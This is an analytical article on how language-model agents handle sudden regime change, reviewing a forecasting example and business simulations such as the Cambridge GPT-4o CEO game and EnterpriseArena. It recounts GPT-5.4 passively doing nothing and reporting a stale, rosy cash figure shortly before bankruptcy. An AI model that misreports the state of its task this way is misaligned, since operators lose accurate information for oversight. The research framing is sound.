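# How robust language-model agents are to sudden regime change

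## What sudden regime change means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools towards a goal and sees the results of its actions. A tool is any software that the model can call, such as a sales database, an order form or a command line. Willison (2025) gives a similar definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." For example, a model that reads a shop's sales every evening, sends an order to the supplier and reads the next evening's sales is an agent, but a model that only answers a single question about how much stock to buy is not. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, also includes the control flow, which is the logic that decides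 which step comes next.

Developers mostly build, prompt and test agents in stable conditions, but an agent running a shop may face conditions that change. A regime is a period in which the rules linking actions to outcomes stay roughly the same. A sudden regime change is an abrupt shift from one regime to another, as when a pandemic empties the street or the supplier's only factory burns down. A Cambridge experiment that put OpenAI's GPT-4o in charge of a simulated car company drew wide attention to the question of how agents cope with such shifts.

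### Where the agent's knowledge sits

An agent's knowledge of how things work is held in three places: its trained weights, its instructions and memory, and its latest observations. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to a text. They capture general regularities, such as sales rising before holidays, but only up to the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. Instructions and memory are text that the harness gives the model, including the operator's orders, notes from earlier weeks, and records found by a search. The latest observations are the tool results of the current run.

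After deployment, the operator can quickly rewrite the agent's instructions, the agent can often add to its own notes, and its observations change at every step, but its weights normally stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) represents such an agent as π_θ(a | o, C), the probability of taking action a given the current observation o and the context C, with fixed weights θ. C contains retrieved memories, task hints and recent history. Because the weights are fixed, the agent can adapt only through C.

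*Always-On Agents* (2026) describes one exception, test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is in use. Another, tested in *Route to Remember* (2026), is to train a user's stored facts into the weights. The resulting model did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not tell when a fact had never been stored. Most deployed agents still keep their memory in text outside the model because memory in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete from and expensive to update (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) adds that changing even one fact in the weights, such as who heads a government, risks side effects on the model's other abilities.

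A regime change makes an agent's weights, saved notes and recent observations conflict. The weights may favour the assumption that a shop's sales are fairly stable, a saved note may read "order 100 a day", and last night's sales may have been 40. Run and Ding define a piece of context as valid if using it leads to better decisions in the current environment than ignoring it would. Validity doesn't depend only on age, because a recent success can mislead after an abrupt change, and an old record can become useful again when an old regime returns. A long context adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues note that models retrieve information less accurately from the middle of a long context, and a one-line notice of a change can easily end up there.

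It is still unclear which part of an agent matters most in practice, but a simulated town provides some evidence. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents to work in a model of a Nepalese tourist district. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome they measured, while deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of them. The memory comparison used only six random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a simulator's chance events), so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better memory will make up for what the model's weights lack.

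### Kinds of change

Distribution shift means that the data or situations a system encounters no longer follow their earlier pattern. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) expresses this formally as P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y) at some time t, where X is the input and y is the outcome. Because P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), the shift can come from a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), in the rule linking inputs to outcomes, P(y | X), or, often, in both.

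*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives a business example of changing inputs, in which a company predicts customers' behavior from their social and economic circumstances, and its mix of customers changes over the years. If each type of customer behaves as before, P(y | X), the probability of each behavior given the inputs, does not change. For an agent, X has to include its own action. If a shop's price cuts used to raise sales by a fifth and now have no effect, P(y | X) has changed, even if the customers are the same.

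What an agent has learned remains true when only the inputs change, although the agent may now be out-of-distribution, that is, in situations unlike those in which its developers trained, tuned or tested it. If the rule changes, those lessons become false, and a long record of success under the old rule may hinder the agent.

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Lucas argued that relationships in past data, such as the one between high inflation and low unemployment, may not hold under a new policy, because firms and households change their behaviour in response. Similarly, if an agent is large enough that competitors and customers react to it, its own actions can cause the change that makes its experience obsolete.

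Changes also differ in speed. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: abrupt change, which happens in a single time step; gradual change, in which the old and new patterns coexist for a while; and incremental change, in which every step differs slightly from the one before. Specialists call all three "concept drift". In everyday usage drift is slow, so it is clearer to keep that word for the slower kinds and call abrupt change "sudden regime change".

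Specialists disagree about whether recurring change counts as drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) treats seasonal change as a recurring drift, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term for changes nobody could foresee, which excludes summer heat. The second view is more useful for an agent, but an agent can foresee the Christmas rush only if it has the calendar in its weights, notes or observations.

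Agents cope much better with a change when they are told what it is. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that a model had solved and altered something its solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agent exactly what had changed, without advice on how to respond, recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. So most of the loss came from difficulty working out what had changed, and the rest came from difficulty acting on it.

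An agent can recognize a change without revising its strategy. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues kept only altered tasks that it could solve at least once. The altered folder was also in place from the first step, so it conflicted with what the models had learned in training, not with anything they had seen earlier in the run. Run and Ding regard a harder case as the central one, in which the context contains evidence from both the old and new regimes and the agent has to decide which still applies.

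Finally, a change may be temporary or lasting. In one version of their town, Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals sharply for 60 simulated hours and then let them fall back. A café owner should work longer hours if she expects the crowd to be gone by the weekend and consider hiring if she expects it to stay, but the two situations look the same on the first morning.

### A worked example

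Suppose a shop has sold 100 units a day for weeks, and demand then drops overnight to 40 and stays there. An agent forecasts each day's demand as the average of the previous ten days and orders that amount. On the first day of the drop, the average still consists entirely of 100s, so the forecast is 60 units too high. Each day after that, one 100 leaves the average and one 40 enters, so the forecast falls by 6 and takes ten days to reach 40. An agent that averages only the previous three days would reach 40 in three days.

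| Day after the drop | Demand | Ten-day forecast | Error | Three-day forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 94 | 54 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 88 | 48 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 82 | 42 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 76 | 36 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 40 | 64 | 24 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 40 | 58 | 18 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 40 | 52 | 12 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 46 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
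| 11 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The ten-day agent over-orders by 330 units in total, more than eight days' sales at the new level. The three-day agent over-orders by 120.

The longer average gives fewer false alarms when demand is noisy. Suppose daily demand in the old regime follows a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 15, each day is independent of the last, and the agent raises an alarm whenever its average falls below 85. Averaging n days divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so it is about 4.7 for the ten-day average and 8.7 for the three-day average. With no real change, the ten-day average falls below 85 on roughly 0.08% of days, or one day in three and a half years. The three-day average does so about fifty times as often, on about 4% of days, or some 15 days a year. When demand really does drop to 40, the three-day average typically falls below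 85 after one day of low sales and the ten-day average after three.

A stricter three-day alarm, set at about 73, would have as few false alarms as the ten-day average and still catch the fall to 40 one day earlier. But it would catch a milder fall, to 80, only by luck, while the ten-day average would typically detect it after eight days. Shorter memories work better for larger breaks, but the agent does not know in advance how large a break will be.

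The ten-day agent shows habit persistence, which means it keeps a routine that worked before the change but no longer does. The three-day agent is prone to overreaction, which means it responds to a shock far more strongly than it should. If demand recovers after three days, the three-day agent forecasts 40 customers for the fourth day, when 100 come. The ten-day agent's forecast never drops below 82 in that case, but it doesn't return to 100 until day 14.

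A language model doesn't have to compute a moving average, but it faces the same trade-off whenever it weighs recent evidence against old. Unlike a moving average, it might also use other kinds of evidence. For example, a news report that the factory across the road has closed would justify cutting the order after a single bad day.

### Measuring robustness

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness to include an agent's ability to recover when its environment changes, such as when a web page's structure changes during a task. Observing an agent during a crisis is not enough to measure this ability, because the agent may perform badly for reasons unrelated to the change.

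An agent that does badly after a regime change may have been bad at the job from the start. To check for this, researchers can use a no-shift control, a run identical to the test run except that the change never happens. Real organizations cannot run such a control. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test built on simulated bank call centers, notes that a manager who moves staff to the evening shift can measure the new waiting times but never sees what the old roster would have produced. A simulator can run both versions. In *CrashGym* (2026), a simulated stock market, paired runs use the same random seed and differ only in whether one mechanism, such as a forced sale of borrowed positions, operates. *CrashGym* also compares the control with itself, so that the true effect is zero by construction.

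Raw scores on altered tasks can mislead about how robust an agent is. Singh and colleagues tested models on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and on altered versions of it. Mistral-Large-3's success rate dropped from 21.1% on the unaltered tasks to 6.9% on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4-mini's dropped from 75.9% to 46.6%. Mistral-Large-3 had the lower score on the altered tasks, but it lost about 14 percentage points, against 29 for GPT-5.4-mini. In proportion to its starting level, Mistral-Large-3 lost more, about two-thirds against two-fifths. Both comparisons are legitimate, and both require the unaltered tasks as a control.

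Comparing an agent's results before and after a shock within one run is a poor way to measure the shock's effect, because long contexts can degrade a model's performance by themselves. An agent may get worse in month eight whether or not a recession arrives in month seven.

The new regime may also be harder for everyone. A rule-based baseline, a fixed strategy that calls no language model, helps estimate how much of the loss was avoidable. In the shop, a very simple rule is to order whatever sold yesterday. It over-orders by 60 units on the first day and by nothing afterwards. Nobody could have avoided those 60 without advance warning, so the other 270 of the ten-day agent's 330 surplus units come from its slowness.

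A baseline comparison also needs a control in which conditions stay the same. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, found that the best model running a simulated cross-border shop fell well behind strategies designed by people. On its own, that result shows that the model was worse at running the shop, but not whether changing conditions caused the gap.

Chance also affects agents' scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores from single runs of the same system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Matching the simulator's seed therefore does not remove all the chance from a comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, but over repeated runs the lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to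 distinguish from zero.

Repeated runs also allow a stricter measure than an agent's average success rate. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts from the chance of succeeding in all k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. The chance of succeeding every time is the relevant figure for a company that depends on the agent every month.

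Averages over a whole run obscure what happens just after a regime change, so evaluators also measure time to recovery. Run and Ding define it as the number of steps after the shift until average performance over a short window reaches a set fraction of what the best policy for the new regime would achieve. The comparison has to be with the new regime because a shop with 40 customers cannot return to the profits it made with 100. If recovery in the shop means a forecast within 10% of demand, the three-day agent recovers on day 4 and the ten-day agent on day 11.

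Survival rate is the share of runs in which a simulated company never runs out of cash, and it can diverge sharply from average profit. For example, an agent might double the company's money in nine runs out of ten and bankrupt it in the tenth. Its average outcome is an 80% gain, but a real company faces shocks one after another, and at those odds it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

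## GPT-4o as chief executive in the Cambridge car-industry simulation

"AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs", published in the Harvard Business Review in September 2024, reported that GPT-4o ran a simulated car company better than people did on most measures but lost the job sooner. The "mostly" refers to a pandemic-style slump. Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and Shahzad Ansari, who teach at Cambridge Judge Business School, wrote the article with Amal Zahra of Strategize, the firm that Mudassir founded and that designed the game.

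### The game and its players

The player is the chief executive of a car company and makes one set of decisions per financial year. Each round allows more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, and there is no fixed winning formula, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. The player tries to maximize the company's market value and keep the job as long as possible. A virtual board sets performance targets and can dismiss the player, which ends the game.

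The researchers described the game as a coarse "digital twin" of the US car industry, meaning a computer model that mirrors the real system. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) lists the real data behind it: past pricing strategies, market shifts, car sales and wider economic events such as the Covid-19 disruption. The designers programmed a Covid-like slump into the game. TechSpot mentions unpredictable changes in demand, collapsing prices and strained supply chains. The slump therefore changed the rule linking actions to outcomes. None of the published accounts mentions the year the slump arrived, its depth, its length or whether players had any warning.

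The experiment ran from February to July 2024. Its 344 participants were either students at Asian universities or managers, some of them senior, at a South Asian bank. The number in each group is not public. OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-May, so the model must have played during the last two and a half months.

### What GPT-4o did well, and when it lost the job

In *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*, Mudassir told Vlamis that GPT-4o did better than the human players on profitability, product design, inventory and pricing. The design task alone had 250,000 possible combinations, and the model's cars were significantly better than people's. He explained that people have personal tastes in features such as a car's shape, whereas the model optimized only for the best value for the customer. The size of these leads is not public either.

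Then the slump came and the board dismissed GPT-4o. The bank's top executives lasted somewhat longer, and the best students longest. The accounts don't give the number of years each lasted.

The authors' explanation is that, before the slump, GPT-4o followed its early successes by pushing growth and profit as hard as it could, while the best students grew more carefully and kept room to adapt. This is overextension, the failure in which an agent pursues growth in good times and keeps no reserve for bad ones. The AI "bet the house", according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Hamza Mudassir on AI outperforming CEOs and creating exec digital twins* (McConnell, 2025).

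An overextended company can look like the better one until the shock. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million in their first year. One puts all its profit into expansion, and its profit grows by 20% a year. The other saves half, and its profit grows by 10% a year. In the fifth year, a slump costs each of them $150 million. This assumption favors the expanding company, since a bigger business would probably lose more.

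| Year | Expanding company's profit ($m) | Cautious company's profit ($m) | Cautious company's savings ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 105 |
| 3 | 144 | 121 | 166 |
| 4 | 173 | 133 | 232 |
| 5 (slump) | −150 | −150 | 82 |

By year 4 the expanding company earns 30% more than its rival. A year later it cannot pay its bills without a loan, while the cautious company still has $82 million. If the slump had never come, the expanding company would have been the better-run one. Players in the Cambridge game were asked to pursue both survival and market value, so whether the expanding company's strategy was a mistake depends on how likely a slump was and how much survival counts relative to market value.

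Mudassir gave Vlamis a different explanation, that GPT-4o "did not have enough information on how to react in time". This describes reacting too slowly after the shock, whereas overextension means failing to prepare before it. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. If the model reacted too slowly, a prompt notice of what had changed might have saved it, as such notices did in many of Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks. If it had already spent its reserves, a notice would have come too late, and the operator would have needed a rule that kept some cash back from the start.

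A simple experiment could separate the two causes by having GPT-4o and a careful student swap companies just before the slump. If GPT-4o then kept its job and the student lost theirs, overextension would be the main cause. No one appears to have tried this.

### Executives, students and the press

Like GPT-4o, the executives played aggressively for the short term, and the board fired them sooner than the students, heise online reports. TechSpot describes the same overconfidence in both the executives and the model. The executives, who had more management experience than the students, therefore behaved more like GPT-4o than the students did.

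That is hard to reconcile with the lesson many readers took away, that humans adapt and AI doesn't. Vlamis's report, which Business Insider also carried, told chief executives that they didn't need to worry for now. Even a later overview from the university's own Cambridge Judge Business School contrasts AI with "human executives, who build in strategic flexibility", although in the experiment the students did that, not the executives. According to the podcast notes, GPT-4o outperformed "hundreds of MBA students and executives", but heise online describes a comparison with four people, the best two students and the best two managers.

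It's also uncertain why the executives did badly. According to McConnell's notes, the students kept experimenting, while the executives quickly found a product that sold and then often stopped playing to protect their reputations, which is caution rather than overconfidence. It's unclear how the researchers counted players who stopped, or whether the two managers in the final comparison were among them. Group size may matter as well. If many more students than managers took part, the best two students would probably beat the best two managers even if the groups were equally able.

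My reading would be too strong if it said that people and GPT-4o failed for the same reason.

The safer conclusion is that careful growth was associated with a longer stay in the job, and that only some people grew their companies carefully.

### How much the experiment can support

The biggest gap is that the business school, heise online and Vlamis don't report how many times GPT-4o played. It may have been once. Because a dismissal ends the game, one unlucky year can decide the result.

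Comparing GPT-4o with only the best human players also puts it at a disadvantage on survival. Suppose 100 students played, GPT-4o was exactly as good as a typical student, and the researchers picked the two students who lasted longest. If all finishing orders were equally likely, both of those students would outlast GPT-4o 98% of the time, so losing to them would be almost no evidence that it was worse than a typical student. Going out before all 100 students would be stronger evidence, because that would happen by luck only 1 time in 101. Heise online writes that the board fired the model faster than any of the student participants, but it also describes a comparison with only the best two, so the sentence may refer only to those two. On design and profit, the same selection makes GPT-4o's result more impressive, because it beat the strongest human players.

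No account mentions a control run without the shock. The human players partly make up for this, since the students' longer survival suggests that a good strategy could soften the slump's effects. But their results don't show that GPT-4o would have kept its job without the slump. The board's targets might have become harder to meet as the company grew, for example, or the model might have played worse as the record of past years got longer.

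The prompt matters too, and it does not appear to be public. The authors write that "even untuned models" can do well "when properly prompted", which suggests they took some care over the wording. GPT-4o would be more likely to overextend if the prompt stressed market value than if it stressed survival. The authors also do not appear to have released the game's code, the yearly decisions or GPT-4o's stated reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether it really kept no reserve.

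Mudassir has a commercial interest in the subject. He is co-founder and chief executive of Strategize Labs, which INSEAD Knowledge describes as a start-up specializing in digital twins and AI. McConnell's notes describe its product as an AI co-pilot for executives. The article's conclusion, that AI should assist chief executives and not replace them, suits a company that sells such assistants. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to replicate it.

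### A similar test with published code

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it uses a different game. It had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology about 20%. Around year 4, foreign competition reduces sales of the established battery, and even a good manager cannot entirely avoid the loss. The player can reduce the loss by cutting costs, and can more than make up for it by having invested in the new technology several years earlier.

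This game can also end in dismissal, which happens if sales fall 50% short of forecast in any one year, if they stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the division loses money three years running. Allen and McDonald ran hundreds of simulations, published their code and compared the models' results with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally. They disguised the names in the game because four of the six models they checked could describe the original and how to win it.

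An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, slightly later than the one in the Cambridge experiment, scored above the students' average. So the model could handle at least one programmed downturn, though this one was much gentler than Cambridge's because it affected one product and the game contained hints that it was coming. The comparison with the students is imperfect, since they played unsupervised and were taking a course on this kind of disruption.

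Three newer models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse and fell below the student average, partly because they were dismissed earlier. They made high profits from the established battery and invested little in its successor. In one run GPT-5 proposed to "pause all" research on the new technology because of long lead times. This is also short-termism, but a cautious kind, almost the opposite of risking everything on one bet. However, another newer model, GPT-5.2, came first when Allen and McDonald switched off dismissal.

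They also tested a second prompt. The standard prompt simply asked for the year's decisions, and the alternative told the models to maximize revenue from the new technology while staying profitable in existing markets. o3-mini scored highest with the standard prompt, but with the alternative it neglected the established battery and ran up losses, and the board fired it much earlier. The missing Cambridge prompt is therefore a serious gap, because a sentence or two of instruction can change a model's performance this much.

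Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Cambridge game with a newer model, and the original result was still the one under discussion in the August 2025 podcast. That result is best treated as a historical finding about one model from 2024. Evidence on newer models comes from other company simulations, such as EnterpriseArena, where they act as chief financial officer through a downturn, and *CEO-Bench* (2026), where they run a start-up for 500 days.

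## EnterpriseArena: language models as chief financial officer through a downturn

EnterpriseArena is a simulated lending company that a language-model agent runs as chief financial officer for up to 132 months. The simulation ends early only if the company runs out of cash. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* introduced EnterpriseArena in March 2026. Unlike the Cambridge car game, it has a published prompt, published rules and results for 11 models.

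### The company and its monthly decision

The company makes consumer loans. It begins with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers who owe about $10,000 each. A new loan takes cash out immediately, while interest and repayments arrive later, so a lender can be profitable on paper and still run out of money.

The agent gets most of its information through tool calls, and it can make only a limited number each month. It can use them to check the bank balance, read financial documents, look up market data or run a cash-flow forecast. It must then end the month with exactly one of three actions: close the books (which brings the accounts up to date), request funds, or pass. It therefore can't update the accounts in a month when it requests funds.

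The harness also clears the conversation every month, so the agent can carry information forward only by writing it in a notepad. The five latest notes appear automatically the next month. The prompt gives long-term solvency as the primary objective, so the failures are unlikely to result from instructions that stressed growth.

The economy follows real data from January 2015 to December 2025 and takes the same path in every run. Only the company's own figures, such as its margins and the share of payments it collects, vary at random. The designers disguised the dates so that a model trained on text about those years couldn't simply remember the 2020 pandemic and prepare for it without reading the signals. A model or a finance professional with a good memory for interest rates might still guess the year, because the two-year Treasury yield that GPT-5.4 looked up in month 0 was 0.55%, which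 matches January 2015.

### Raising money and keeping score

The company can raise money by selling new shares (equity) or by borrowing. An equity request succeeds with probability

p_equity(t) × 0.75^n

where p_equity(t) depends on how nervous the stock market is in month t, and n is the number of equity rounds the company has already completed. After three rounds the odds are 42% of what they would otherwise be. A request to borrow succeeds with probability

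p_debt(t) × max(0, 1 − 1.5 × max(0, L − 0.5))

where p_debt(t) depends on credit conditions and L is the company's debt divided by its equity. Borrowing carries no penalty until L passes 0.5, and it becomes impossible at about 1.17. A successful request brings in between 70% and 100% of the amount requested. The money arrives one to six months later, with each delay equally likely.

A company that goes bankrupt scores zero. One that survives to the end scores

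5 × revenue over the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Checking the bank balance every month for 132 months would cost $660,000 in tool-call charges, while the best model averaged $78.8 million, so the charge was no reason to stop checking.

The treatment of cash is a bigger weakness. The formula leaves out debt and the share of the company that existing owners give up when it sells new stock, so every dollar raised and still held at the end adds a dollar to the score. The two finance professionals who played the game finished with an average of $136.7 million in cash, about 90% of their average score. Real owners would want to know why their company held so much money from lenders and investors. EnterpriseArena can show whether an agent prepares for bad times, but not much about how large a reserve is worth the cost of raising it.

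### Why the reserve has to come before the downturn

Suppose a lender has enough cash for six more months, requests funds every month, and receives the money at once if a request succeeds. Each request has a 25% chance of success, close to the 24% success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that survived most often. The chance that all six requests fail is 0.75^6, or about 18%.

The delay makes this much worse. A request that succeeds in the first month always pays out in time, because the longest delay is six months, but one that succeeds in the sixth month pays out in time only if the delay is one month, which happens one time in six. Across all cases, the lender fails about 41% of the time.

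The simulator is even harsher because the agent learns the outcome of a request only after the delay. Logs in *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study on the same benchmark, also show the simulator rejecting a second request while the first is pending. With one request at a time, the lender goes bankrupt about 66% of the time.

| How fundraising works | Lender fails if it starts 6 months before cash runs out | Lender fails if it starts 18 months before |
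|---|---|---|
| Monthly requests, paid at once | 18% | 0.6% |
| Monthly requests, paid after 1–6 months | 41% | 1.3% |
| One request at a time, outcome and money after 1–6 months | 66% | 26% |

The example keeps the odds at 25% throughout, but they would probably be better in good times, which strengthens the case for asking early. The example also assumes that one successful request is enough, which would not be true if the request were for too little money.

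### Results by model

One of the two professionals had more than 8 years of experience in corporate finance, and the other had more than 14. Each played the full simulation with the same tools and actions as the models.

| Player | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average money raised ($m) | Average score ($m) | Passes, share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | 131 | 207.1 | 152.2 | 2.3% |
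| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | 96 | 61.9 | 26.1 | 82.9% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 73.0 | 29.2 | 82.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 20% | 63 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20% | 68 | 26.7 | 16.1 | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 94.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 50 | 11.4 | 0 | 88.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 0 | 76.1% |
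| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 5.5 | 0 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 1.7 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0% | 38 | 0 | 0 | 92.5% |

The professionals built their reserves to more than $150 million on average in the first 20 months, and closed the books in 94% of months. Their cash never fell much below the $15 million they started with. The reported averages and spreads imply that one raised about $110 million, all in equity, while the other raised about $304 million and borrowed half of it. These quite different financing plans both worked, and both built a large reserve early.

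Qwen3.5-9B was the only model to build a comparable reserve, which peaked at $100 million on average. It did so by making many requests. Its action shares imply about 16 per run, of which about 4 succeeded and brought in roughly $24 million each. The professionals asked for far more at a time, and mostly when they were likely to get it. They made four or five requests each, of which about three succeeded and brought in roughly $69 million apiece.

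Cash also rose for a while in companies that raised no outside money. Llama-3.3-70B never received any, yet its cash peaked at $38.8 million on average before running out. GPT-5.4's first forecast suggests that cash rose because the loan book was shrinking, with repayments exceeding new lending. A shrinking loan book is a bad sign for a lender, whose future income comes from its loans, even though it makes the cash balance look healthy.

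### Passivity

An agent fails through passivity when it stops acting, or analyzes without acting, while conditions worsen. The EnterpriseArena paper examines two failed runs in detail, which together show both forms.

GPT-5.4 started well. In month 0 it made nine tool calls, read the cash-flow statement and worked out that growth in lending had consumed $52.1 million in a year. It concluded that the company had to slow its growth or raise capital soon to survive. It then ran the forecast tool with the default settings. The forecast showed cash doubling to about $30 million within a year, and GPT-5.4 abandoned its conclusion.

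It passed in each of the next 26 months and made no tool calls in 15 of them. Cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, fell to $1.9 million by month 34 and recovered to $15 million by month 52. The model did not raise money even after nearly running out of cash. In month 58 it described cash as "healthy at $6.3M", which was the previous month's figure. The company had $0.55 million left and went bankrupt the next month. One tool call would have shown the true balance, though by then it was much too late to raise funds.

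Across all five of its runs, GPT-5.4 appears to have requested money only once. The request succeeded.

From month 1 to month 17, Qwen3.5-397B ran the forecast 25 times and checked market data 20 times, but it never opened the financial documents. It treated the loan growth rate as its main strategic choice, moving between 0.89%, 2% and 3% a month. None of the three monthly actions sets loan growth, so it was only changing an assumption in the forecast. While it repeatedly confirmed its 3% plan, the actual loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. It ran four more forecasts in month 31 and finally requested money in month 33, with $261,000 in the bank. The money would have taken at least a month to arrive, and the company failed before then.

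Both models followed a forecast over evidence about the company itself, and their problems began well before the downturn. GPT-5.4 passed from the first month, when raising money was easiest, so its passivity can't have been a reaction to the downturn. Doing nothing looked fine early on because cash was rising anyway. In this way GPT-5.4's passivity resembles habit persistence, except that the habit had never helped the company.

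The number of tool calls is a poor guide to which agents are passive. The professionals made 0.2 a month, fewer than GPT-5.4's 0.8. Among newer models, Lu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 0.13 calls a month, raised $152 million on average and survived 44% of its runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made nearly 19 calls a month, raised nothing and never survived.

### How far to trust the numbers

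The first version of the paper reports that only 16% of model runs survived, but the survival rates in its table average 19% across the 11 models. The table prints an average of 26%, which includes the human players. The 16% figure matches the survival rate without Gemini-3.1-Pro, as the other ten models survived 8 of 50 runs.

Gemini's 50% survival rate is also odd, because five runs can't produce it. The spread of its scores and lifespans is consistent with two runs, one that lasted to the end and one that failed around month 61. With only two Gemini runs, the total is 9 survivals in 52 runs, or 17%. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, but Gemini's second place in the table is based on a single success.

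The revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four agent frameworks, and 15.4% of its runs survived. The low overall rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one framework. The revision traces failures to a chain of problems in what agents observe, when they act and how much capital they request, which fits the gap between Qwen3.5-9B's small capital raises and the professionals' large ones.

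Comparisons between individual models are much less reliable. Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while Qwen3.5-397B, which is over 40 times larger, survived one. If the two models were equally good and survived five of their ten runs between them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the smaller model is better, though they are good evidence that size does not guarantee survival here.

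It is also unclear how much the economy contributed to the failures. The paper reports that most of them occurred between months 40 and 60, when external conditions turned from favorable to adverse. But many runs must have ended before month 40, because Llama-3.3-70B lasted only 38 months on average and the Qwen3.5-397B run described above ended soon after month 33. The averages and spreads of the models' lifespans are about what one would expect if most failures occurred close to either month 33 or month 60.

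If month 0 is January 2015, month 33 is October 2017 and month 60 is January 2020. The United States was not in recession in either month, and the pandemic recession came later. Interest rates were higher than in 2015, which may have contributed to the collapse in cash, but the collapse could also come from the way the simulator models the loan book. I would not treat these failures as clear evidence of how agents respond to sudden regime change.

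Running the same models with the market data held at their early, favorable values for all 132 months would help settle this. If GPT-5.4 still went bankrupt around month 33 or month 60, the downturn would not be the cause. No such control has been published. Every run also uses the same economic path, so the results can't show whether Qwen3.5-9B's approach would work if the bad years came first or if investors stayed away for several years.

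The human comparison is useful mainly because it proves that the game is winnable. Two players are too few to estimate how often finance professionals would survive, and they could remember the previous month, whereas the harness wiped the models' conversation. A rule-based baseline would also be useful, because a fixed rule beats every model tested in CEO-Bench, the start-up simulation, and one might do so here. For example, the rule could be to request a large equity round every month until cash passes $100 million and close the books after that.

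### More runs, and a written procedure

Lu and colleagues, at Google and two universities, tested four models in September 2026, apparently with 50 runs for each setting. They describe three crises, in months 32, 59 and 112, which the agent doesn't know about in advance. In the second, the share of loans repaid drops to 60%. In the third, it drops to 40% and new funding becomes very hard to get. In the original paper, the collection rate never falls below 85%, so Lu and colleagues may have used a modified, harsher simulator.

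All runs reached the first crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived to the end in 44% of them, Grok 4.1 Fast in 26%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 50% to 6% could be due to chance or a harsher simulator. At a true survival rate of 6%, two runs would include at least one survivor about 12% of the time.

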